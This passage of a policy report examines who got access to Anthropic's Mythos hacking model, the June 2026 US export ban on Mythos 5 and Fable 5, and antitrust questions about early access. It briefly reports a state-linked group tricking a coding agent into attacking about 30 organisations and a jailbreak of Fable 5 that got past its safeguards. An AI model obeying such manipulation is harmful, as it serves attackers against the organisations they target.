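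Outsiders cannot tell how many eurozone banks had access to Mythos. When S&P Global asked large European banks about the model in May, Deutsche Bank would not discuss specific models, and Standard Chartered and UBS declined to comment. Banks have good reasons to keep quiet about their security tools, so their silence is poor evidence of whether they had access.

### The Federal Reserve had to wait too

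The Federal Reserve helped raise the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos in April, but it did not have access to the model for at least three months afterwards. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report, quotes Fed chair Kevin Warsh's Senate testimony of 15 July: "We are not the deciders as to who has access." The Fed had been asking for Mythos and other advanced models for itself and for other institutions. CNBC could not establish whether the Fed got access later in July.

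Strangely, the Fed did not have the model, although JPMorganChase, a bank it supervises, did. A British government institute had tested the model three months before Warsh's testimony. Constantin counts the US government among the roughly 200 users of Mythos Preview, so other parts of the government had access too. The Fed also runs its own payment systems, including Fedwire, which banks use for large transfers, and repairs to Microsoft's or Cisco's products don't cover that code.

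Nationality only partly explains who got access. Anthropic chose its first users largely for the software they make or maintain, and central banks make little software that others install. Nationality still mattered, especially after June, when Mythos 5 returned to approved US organisations first. US institutions could also be left out, but they did not have to wait for the US government to approve exports.

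### Countries with no public record

Who got access in Japan, India, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Africa and Latin America is much less clear. Anthropic named neither the members nor the 15 or more countries in its June expansion, so its announcement does not show whether a Japanese bank or a Brazilian ministry got the model. There is no dated case from any of these places like those of ENISA and the British banks.

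Even if the expansion reached 30 countries, twice the figure Anthropic gave, more than 150 members of the United Nations had no organisation in it. A few of those countries may have had one among the original 50 users, whose names are also mostly secret.

Some of these countries benefited from repairs to shared software such as the health information system DHIS2. But a finance ministry with its own tax software had to hope that Anthropic would give it access, or use another model.

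Google's larger Fairwind Program may have reached countries that Glasswing did not, but the number of partners alone does not show which ones.

### Access in late 2026

By autumn, organisations abroad could scan their code through Claude Security or apply for Mythos 5.1 under criteria Anthropic published in October. British banks that spent the spring waiting for a decision can now apply, although it is not clear how many of the large ones have been accepted.

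Existing Glasswing members move to the least restricted level, but their access still depends on Washington because the US government helps to vet each member. NATO was a member by September, according to Techzine, but that does not mean it has used the model to search its own networks. Techzine also counts ENISA, an EU agency, as a member. If so, ENISA should now be able to get Mythos 5.1, but only after US officials have helped to vet it. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed that this has happened.

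Governments that want only to test such a model can also download Kimi K3.1 Pro, without asking an American company or the US government.

### Who knew about the December cryptography discoveries?

Governments can get early warning through access to a model, or from other governments that tell them about a particular danger before the public hears of it. In the week of 30 November, US officials urged organisations to switch to newer encryption faster because of unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said the discoveries were separate from the results on newer, lattice-based encryption that Anthropic published that week.

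Early notice matters more for weaknesses in encryption than for most software flaws. Banks, governments and websites all over the world rely on the same few encryption methods, and replacing one can take years because every system that uses it has to change. A country that hears about a weakness months early can start by replacing the method in its most sensitive systems.

The British agency's confirmation shows that Britain knew of the discoveries by that week. It is not known when Britain first learned of them, or whether the EU, Canada, Japan or any other government was told about them before the American warning.

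## What happened when Washington decided who could use the models?

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from supplying its two newest models to foreigners without a licence, and within hours Anthropic had switched both off for every customer worldwide. The models were Mythos 5, the restricted hacking model, and Fable 5, which was on public sale. The government lifted the ban 18 days later. By then it had cleared one list of organisations to use Mythos 5 and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a new model.

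### From the executive order to the ban

On 2 June, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before any other partner, and can work with officials to choose the next "trusted partners". The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models where appropriate, but it has no similar provision for allied countries. One clause rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

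Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 a week later. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were American, so it disabled both models for everyone.

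Businesses that had built the models into their daily work had to stop mid-task, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They usually had no claim against Anthropic, which was obeying a legal order. The letter named only the two new models, so Anthropic could keep supplying Mythos Preview. Some Glasswing members kept their access to it, while ENISA temporarily lost the prospect of access.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Its main provision, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. A French engineer at a New York bank on the list could use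 Mythos 5 again, but a bank in Paris could not.

A third letter, dated 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Organisations Anthropic chose |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
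| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, with tighter safeguards | The listed US organisations, then some partners abroad by mid-July |

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had planned to release its new model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June, but instead released it to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said the government had asked for it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI complied but objected to the process becoming "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration agreed to a broad launch, so most customers waited about two weeks.

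OpenAI received only a request, but it had just seen what could happen to a developer that refused one. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control agency, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, therefore calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

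A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. The report also cited two unnamed people who said the administration was now dictating which companies got the newest models. The official was right that no law requires approval, but a developer that releases a model against the government's wishes risks losing its foreign customers overnight, and its American customers too if it cannot tell the two groups apart.

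### How export law reached an online service

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a government licence before they go abroad. Normally BIS publishes a rule, and exporters check their product and its destination against it.

An "is-informed" letter is quicker. BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, and the requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Kessler told Congress that such a letter does not need agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications.

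BIS had used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia had received some as recently as 2025. Earlier letters typically concerned particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but the Anthropic letter covered every foreign person in the world.

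The law can also treat sharing controlled technology inside the United States as an export. If a colleague in a San Francisco office gives controlled technology to an Indian citizen on a temporary visa, this counts as an export to India. Lawyers call it a deemed export. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents, and it covers only the "release" of technology or source code.

The rule fits some of Anthropic's staff well. An engineer who works directly with a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the technology itself. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls.

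An ordinary customer gets answers over the internet but never receives the weights or the code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and the cloud industry relied on that advice. In 2016 BIS added that potential access to technology did not by itself count as a release. Mayer Brown considers the June letter new because the Commerce Department controlled an AI model itself rather than its weights or source code, and treated remote access to the model as an export.

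Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* also describes a practical problem with applying export rules to AI models, which is that the rules were designed for single transfers of an identifiable item. A company can check who is buying a crate of chips before shipping it, but Anthropic would have to know the nationality of each person who typed a question, in any country.

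The government could defend its reading in at least two ways. Rozenshtein notes that some answers may themselves be controlled technology, since an exploit could be information needed for a cyberattack. A ban on all foreign access would then be a precaution, justified only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a second argument, based on distillation, where a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. If a rival could copy the model's abilities this way, access might count as a release.

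The Harvard essay finds neither argument convincing. Lutnick's letter named the models rather than particular answers. The deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though experts can partly reconstruct source code from them, so the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough to trigger the rule in the past.

The letter's legal basis was also narrower than the ban. One of its two grounds was a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, which does not obviously justify cutting off an office worker in Canada. The other was a general power over emerging technologies essential to national security.

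In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this authority. The bill suggests this but does not prove it, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already claims.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the ban. The government withdrew the ban a week later, so the case may never produce a ruling on whether using an online model counts as an export.

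### The AI Diffusion Framework

The United States briefly had a published rule on exporting AI models. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Woodward and Rogoyski write that it required licences for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies had preferential access, countries under an arms embargo were almost completely shut out, and all other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import. Some allies in this last group complained.

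The Trump administration announced the repeal in May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, and said the rule would have "stifled American innovation". It did not replace the rule. However, the 2018 Act remained in force, and Lutnick relied on it a year later.

In some ways the June ban was harsher than the Biden framework, which the administration had scrapped. The framework controlled copies of a model's weights, so a bank in Milan could have kept using an American model over the internet without a licence. It also had a published threshold and treated close allies better than other countries. The repeal left the administration with fewer ways to act narrowly. Just Security argued in June that unless the government would consider broader AI safety rules, Commerce might be left with only private letters to individual companies.

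### Was the danger real?

The government had reason to worry about foreign hackers using American models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic did not sell to China, but its restrictions had not kept the group out. According to Reuters (2026), Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the new models.

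The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated one on Fable 5. News reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also cites an official who said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

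In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It wrote that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said the few flaws it saw the model find were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a security researcher who had reviewed the findings agreed that they showed ordinary defensive work.

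Both sides therefore accepted that a jailbreak existed, but disagreed about what an attacker could do with it. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". Outsiders cannot tell who was right without seeing that evaluation.

The way the models returned is consistent with a real concern about jailbreaks. Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, came back first, and Fable 5, which anyone can buy, came back later with tighter safeguards. It is harder to explain why the ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, since, as Rozenshtein pointed out, this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

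Some critics suspected the June ban was revenge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February after a dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the ban. The request to OpenAI on 26 June is evidence that revenge was not the only motive, because the government had no similar quarrel with OpenAI. But officials may still have treated Anthropic's refusal more harshly because of the earlier dispute.

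### The objections

Much of the criticism was about procedure. Chip exporters can check their products against published measures such as processor speed, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes, but Anthropic had no published limit on hacking ability to check Fable 5 against. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argued that even a sound technical case needs a structured process. In Congress, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected to making major policy through private letters.

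Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Some secrecy is also reasonable, because detailed tests of hacking ability could show attackers which skills to train into their own models. But as Tech Policy Press proposes, the government could keep the tests secret and still publish a simple threshold, such as the computing power used in training, so developers know whether to expect a review. Mayer Brown notes that BIS already has a public category for new technologies that do not yet fit its lists.

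Allies separately complained that the ban covered security specialists in partner countries and that only American organisations were on the list of 26 June, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out. An exemption for allied citizens would have done little good on 12 June, because Anthropic could not distinguish a Danish user from a Russian one. By 26 June, however, the government was clearing named organisations rather than nationalities, so it could have listed the Bank of England as easily as a bank in New York.

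Other critics said the ban hurt the people it was meant to protect. Experts quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". That was true, but the direct loss was probably small. In the simple model of the race between defenders and attackers, with the same invented rates, a firm that gets the new model 18 days late loses the race on less than one extra flaw in every 100. A foreign firm that waited until mid-July would lose it on between one and two more. Even these figures are too high for members that still had Mythos Preview. The loss would be much greater if foreign firms stopped relying on American security tools for fear of another ban.

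That fear could also help China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a July analysis from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, which argued that improvised American controls on AI models could benefit Chinese developers. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* reported that customers in Europe and Asia were looking for less erratic suppliers, and noted that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model that customers run themselves. Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, four days after the ban began.

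There is little evidence yet of how many customers switched. Those who lost Fable 5 could still buy other American models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the ban did not force anyone to buy Chinese models. Chinese models carry a political risk too. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future releases, for example if attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests. Beijing could not recall copies people had already downloaded, though.

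Washington faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption. The knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely abandoned the controls by 2000. Mythos 5 is easier to control because its weights stay on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run. The comparison fits open-weight models better, because anyone can copy them.

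### Weaponized interdependence

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published a theory that many people now apply to AI. Global networks tend to depend on a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can use it against others, a strategy they named "weaponized interdependence". The state can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect"). Their examples included SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. When SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, those banks lost their normal route for moving money abroad.

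Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI (the most capable models) fits the same pattern, with a few American companies as the hub. The June ban showed that Washington could close the hub within hours, but the theory fits less well in other respects.

A state that weaponises a hub normally excludes a chosen target and keeps the network running for everyone else, but the June ban cut off American customers too. The 26 June list fit the theory better because it readmitted American organisations but not foreign ones.

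Coercion also normally involves a demand, and Washington's dispute was with Anthropic, not Europe. In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, rejected the idea of a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. The US government could still use the same power to bargain. After the repeal of the Diffusion Framework, the law firm Jenner & Block suggested in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that new AI export restrictions might give the United States leverage in trade negotiations.

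Leaving an AI supplier is also easier than leaving SWIFT. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a company can change its AI model without asking its trading partners to do the same. Open-weight models tend to catch up with the best closed ones within months. American control therefore matters most for the newest abilities, and it lasts only as long as American developers release the best models.

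The panopticon effect has received less attention but may matter more to a foreign ministry. Anyone who uses a hosted model to search private code for weaknesses sends that code to the provider and gets back a list of them. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. There is no public evidence that American agencies have used such data to watch allies.

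The theory also predicts that countries will look for alternatives even if nobody has threatened them. The United States was an ally and let civilians use GPS for free, but Europe still built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because Washington might deny it the signal in a crisis.

### How allied leaders reacted

President Emmanuel Macron of France drew a similar conclusion about AI, saying publicly that European governments could not rely on AI that could disappear from one day to the next, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, who cite the Peterson Institute. France hosted the G7 summit the week after the ban. On 17 June, Trump sat between Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at a meeting there with the leaders of the G7 and partner countries.

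No other allied head of government appears to have criticised the ban as openly. Officials below that level were more diplomatic. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked for a more cooperative approach, and the European Commission kept negotiating. Their restraint is weak evidence of what they thought of the ban, because Britain and the EU were trying to get access to Mythos at the time.

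Analysts in allied countries were blunter. Chatham House called Washington's approach volatile. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that who may use these models was quietly becoming a matter of national security rather than open politics.

### The rules in late 2026

Foreign customers no longer need an American licence to use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and no public rule requires one for other AI models on sale. Is-informed letters are private, however, so another developer could have received one without outsiders knowing.

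In November BIS published a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November these chips have needed a licence if they go into data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Because it controls the chips themselves, the rule does not depend on the claim that using a model is an export.

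The voluntary framework for reviewing models has been complete since early August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft while US allies were still waiting to see it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for its release (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

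The framework does not cover open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, who said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3. American developers may therefore hold back a model for review while a Chinese company publishes a similarly capable one for anyone to download.

The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it bars such sharing during the review, Britain's AI Security Institute, which got early access to Mythos Preview, may have to wait for the next model until American officials finish reviewing it.

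## Does early access give the chosen firms an unfair advantage in the market?

Early access probably helped some of the chosen firms make their products safer before their rivals could, but there is little sign so far that it won them customers. A competition case against Anthropic would probably fail, mainly because other developers caught up within months. Neither conclusion is certain, because buyers cannot see how many flaws a product still has, and no court is known to have ruled on an AI model released in this way.

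Early access could help a firm compete with its rivals by making its products safer, lowering the cost of its security work, giving its staff earlier experience with a strong model, or helping it make sales.

### Safer products

The best evidence is for safer products. An appendix to Mosk's study gives the average number of flaws published each month for several pairs of direct competitors:

| Firm | Main market | Launch partner? | January 2024 to March 2026 | June to September 2026 |
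|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Chips | Yes | 11.5 | 67.0 |
| AMD | Chips | No | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Intel | Chips | No | 25.5 | 17.8 |
| Cisco | Network equipment | Yes | 27.8 | 74.8 |
| Arista | Network equipment | No | 1.8 | 16.2 |
| Juniper | Network equipment | No | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Security | Yes | 5.3 | 14.0 |
| Fortinet | Security | No | 16.0 | 8.2 |
| Check Point | Security | No | 0.6 | 2.8 |

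NVIDIA, the launch partner in chips, seems to have pulled ahead. It published almost six times as many flaws in the summer as before the launch, while AMD and Intel published fewer. But AMD had published 26.5 a month in April and May, slightly more than NVIDIA, so part of the summer difference may be timing. Results in the other two markets are mixed. Arista's count grew faster than Cisco's, and Check Point's grew faster than Palo Alto's, though Arista and Check Point both started from very low counts. Some of the firms marked "No" may also have got access in June.

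Even if NVIDIA's products became safer, its customers may not have noticed. A long list of published flaws can look like careless work and gives customers more patches to install. No published study appears to show buyers moving to the chosen firms because their products became safer.

Madhavi Singh, an antitrust scholar, warned in the University of Chicago's ProMarket that Google could secure its browser while its competitors were denied the same chance. But Apple and Microsoft were also partners, and Mozilla used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox. Smaller browsers such as Brave and Opera are built on Chrome's open-source code, so they can adopt many of Google's repairs.

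### Cheaper work and earlier experience

There is almost no evidence that early access made security work cheaper. If Anthropic had divided its $100 million in credits equally among the roughly 50 original users, each would have received about $2 million. That sum is tiny for Apple, but it could matter to a small security company whose rival has to pay. Members also needed staff to check the model's findings and fix the flaws. They probably didn't save on bug bounties either, because the number of published reports from outsiders to the Glasswing firms tripled after the launch.

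Cloud Software Group, which owns the remote-work software maker Citrix, said that Mythos Preview would speed up its search for flaws. This is the company's own forecast, and it does not address cost.

Early access also gives members experience, which is harder to measure. They learn which tasks suit the model, how to check its findings and how to organise repairs. Cloudflare wrote in May that it had tried Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories to see what it would find and how it worked, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Anthropic Project Glasswing*. The research firm Forrester argued in *Project Glasswing* that the first services company to build a business around such findings would take the profits that penetration testing (paid, authorised attacks) was about to lose. Forrester estimated that companies had roughly 18 months to establish themselves before the service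 became routine.

Forrester offered no data to support its forecast of 18 months, which would end around October 2027. The forecast holds only if experience stays valuable much longer than the lead in models, which lasted about five months for network attacks. It may, since a team that has learned to handle thousands of reports can use the same methods with the next model. But a latecomer can learn those methods with another company's model. Anthropic also promised to report publicly on what it had learned within 90 days of the launch, which would give outsiders some of the lessons for free.

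### A selling point

Security vendors clearly think membership helps them sell. According to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*, Palo Alto's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, wrote that Anthropic was helping ensure defenders were "the ones with the superior stack". Akamai told customers it was proud to take part, and SonicWall (2026) issued a press release about testing Mythos 5 on its own software. The data security company Cohesity did the same for Mythos Preview, according to TechIntelPro's *Cohesity Gains Access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview via Project Glasswing* (2026). None of this shows that a customer chose a vendor because of its membership.

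Share prices are mixed evidence of an advantage. On the day of the launch, CrowdStrike's shares rose 6.2 per cent and Palo Alto's nearly 5 per cent, according to Stocktwits' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge*. Two days later, investors again worried that AI would disrupt the security business, and CrowdStrike fell 7.5 per cent and Palo Alto 3.9 per cent. Among vendors that were not named partners, Zscaler fell 11.4 per cent that day and SentinelOne 5.4 per cent, so being a partner did not protect CrowdStrike from a larger fall than SentinelOne's.

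The whole cybersecurity industry recovered in May. According to Webull (2026), Fortinet had gained 54 per cent in the month by 21 May, ahead of the two launch partners, CrowdStrike with 46 per cent and Palo Alto with 38. The partners gained 42 per cent on average, compared with 31 per cent for the ten other companies on Webull's list. But the list includes only shares that had risen by more than 20 per cent, and two partners are too few for a fair comparison. Nobody seems to have published an event study, which would compare each share's movement with the movement expected from the wider market, for members and non-members separately.

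Vendors without access to Mythos could also profit from it. Steve Giguere, an AI specialist at Check Point, told SecurityBrief UK that he was discussing the model with customers. If fear of Mythos led companies to spend more on security, vendors inside and outside Glasswing would both have gained, which fits the May rally.

### Security vendors outside the United States

Foreign competitors of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto, such as Israel's Check Point and Japan's Trend Micro, were not named as partners in April, but neither were the American vendors Fortinet and Zscaler.

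Some companies with foreign roots got access later. Sophos, which is based in Britain but owned by an American investment firm, announced in *Sophos joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that it had Mythos 5. Checkmarx, which was founded in Israel and sells tools for finding flaws in code, joined on 3 September (Checkmarx, 2026). Check Point does not appear to have announced that it joined, and Trend Micro's position is unclear. Either may have access without having said so, and both have been able to apply under published criteria since October.

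CrowdStrike and Palo Alto therefore had a lead of several months over these rivals. That lead could affect sales for much longer, because large customers often sign security contracts for years at a time. Nobody has published figures on contracts won or lost because of Mythos.

### Partners with several roles

Amazon, Google and Microsoft used Mythos Preview, hosted it on their clouds and sold AI models of their own. They have also invested in the companies that make the leading models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, Google parent Alphabet's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and NVIDIA up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

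Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, a month after the launch, at a valuation of $965 billion. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) reports that large cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of this. Some investors also sell computing services to Anthropic, so they can profit from its growth through both their investment and those sales.

At least four of the eleven outside launch partners had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. Anthropic had good reason to choose these four anyway, because they make cloud services, operating systems and chips that most of the world depends on, though the choice looks like favouritism. Apple and the Linux Foundation were also partners, and neither had a known stake. Investors don't always act in Anthropic's favour. Amazon reportedly demonstrated the jailbreak that led to the June export ban.

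The cloud companies probably earned little from hosting the model itself. The $100 million in credits equals about 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's annualised sales in May, which were above $47 billion. All three clouds offered Mythos Preview, so none could use it to win customers from the other two, but smaller clouds such as France's OVH had nothing similar to offer.

A cloud company could gain more if approved customers also moved other work to it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Amazon's account teams would contact the approved organisations directly. The model ran only in Amazon's Virginia data centres, which may have deterred foreign companies that must keep their code in their own country.

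The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2025), an American think tank, argues in an abstract that partnerships between large technology firms and AI start-ups often help competition because they give the start-ups money, computing power and customers. Anthropic's growth supports this. But the argument concerns Anthropic's ability to compete with Google. It doesn't address whether early access makes it harder for Check Point to compete with Palo Alto Networks in cybersecurity.

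### When must a company supply its rivals in the EU?

EU law lets most companies choose their customers. A company has special duties only if it is dominant, meaning it can largely ignore competitors and customers over a sustained period. The European Commission's 2009 enforcement guidance said two years was normally long enough to count as sustained. In April 2026 Anthropic arguably had the only model of its kind, but GPT-5.5 came fairly close on some tests within weeks, and anyone could download a similar model by the autumn. A claim would therefore probably fail for lack of dominance, before a court considered whom Anthropic had left out.

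If Anthropic were dominant, the usual test would come from a 1998 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Oscar Bronner, a small Austrian newspaper publisher, wanted a much larger competitor to deliver its paper to homes. The court said a refusal breaks the law only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking, has no objective justification, and denies that company a service it cannot do business without and cannot realistically replace. Bronner could use the post or sell through shops, so it did not meet the test.

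Check Point would not meet that standard either, because it stayed in business without Mythos and could use other strong models. A Chinese phone maker would have had a harder time finding an American substitute, but it had Chinese models and kept selling phones.

A 2025 judgment gives excluded firms a better argument. A company in Italy's Enel group had made an app for finding and booking electric car chargers, and Google had refused to let the app work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The court ruled that the company did not have to prove it could not survive without Android Auto, because Google had built the system for other companies to use as well as itself. It was enough that access would make the app more attractive to consumers and that the refusal could harm competition.

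Anthropic also opened Mythos Preview to other companies, and it sells its own code-scanning service, Claude Security, which competes with some security vendors. An excluded vendor could argue that the 2025 rule applies. But the case was about connecting an app to a platform, and no court is known to have extended the rule to using an AI model. Google could also have refused if access would have made the platform unsafe. Anthropic could make a similar argument, but it would have to explain why it could trust CrowdStrike but not Check Point with the model, and before October it had no published standard to cite.

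EU law also forbids a dominant supplier from treating similar customers differently in a way that distorts competition between them. This rule fits an excluded security vendor's complaint more closely, because Anthropic supplied some of the vendor's competitors. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the different treatment must tend to distort competition, not merely put a customer at a disadvantage. The vendor would need evidence of lost sales or higher costs, or at least a convincing account of why they were likely, and it would still have to prove that Anthropic is dominant.

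### When does US law require it?

American courts are even more reluctant to make a company deal with its rivals. The best-known exception is a 1985 Supreme Court case against a company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado. The company had ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth, and even refused to sell that owner tickets at the normal price. It gave up profitable sales to weaken a smaller rival, and it lost the case. In 2004 the Supreme Court described this case as close to the outer limit of liability.

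Anthropic had never sold Mythos Preview to the vendors it left out, so it had no profitable arrangement to end. Its 2025 ban on Chinese-owned companies is a little more like the Aspen case, because Anthropic gave up some paying customers, partly on the grounds that they could use Claude's answers to train competing models. But it also gave security reasons, and a company that challenged the ban would have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power, which would be very difficult because OpenAI and Google sell similar models.

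### When does cooperation between competitors break the rules?

An excluded firm doesn't need to prove that Anthropic is dominant if it can show an illegal agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar rule. US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

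Singh argues that Glasswing could be an illegal group boycott, in which companies agree to keep rivals away from something they need. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that a boycott can be automatically illegal only if it involves an agreement between direct competitors. Anthropic says it chose the members itself. If members such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto had no say in keeping out a rival such as Zscaler, then Anthropic was a supplier choosing its customers, which is not a boycott. Evidence that partners had asked Anthropic to exclude a competitor, such as an email, would change the case, but none is public.

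Singh's other concern is the exchange of information. Anthropic said that partners would share information and best practices where they could, and the partners include direct competitors. Telling a competitor about a flaw in shared software helps everyone who uses it, but if the same engineers discussed prices or plans for new products, they could break the law even without agreeing on a price. There is no public evidence that they had such discussions.

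Singh also worries that partners could use the model to improve their commercial products and not only to make systems safer. For a security company, the two are hard to separate. Checkmarx said it would use Mythos 5 to strengthen its own vulnerability detection, which is what it sells, and promised to share what it learned with other security specialists. Stronger detection is still defensive work, but it could help Checkmarx compete with vendors without access.

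### How good is Anthropic's defence?

Anthropic's strongest reason for the restriction is that Mythos Preview could have helped attackers. Singh compares its warning to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay the release of GPT-2, which never caused the large-scale harm that some people feared. The comparison is weak because outside testers confirmed that Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models. But the security reason is weaker now that attackers can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic would find it harder to defend keeping the original Mythos Preview from a respectable security company. Anthropic removed much of that problem in October by opening Mythos 5.1 to more security teams.

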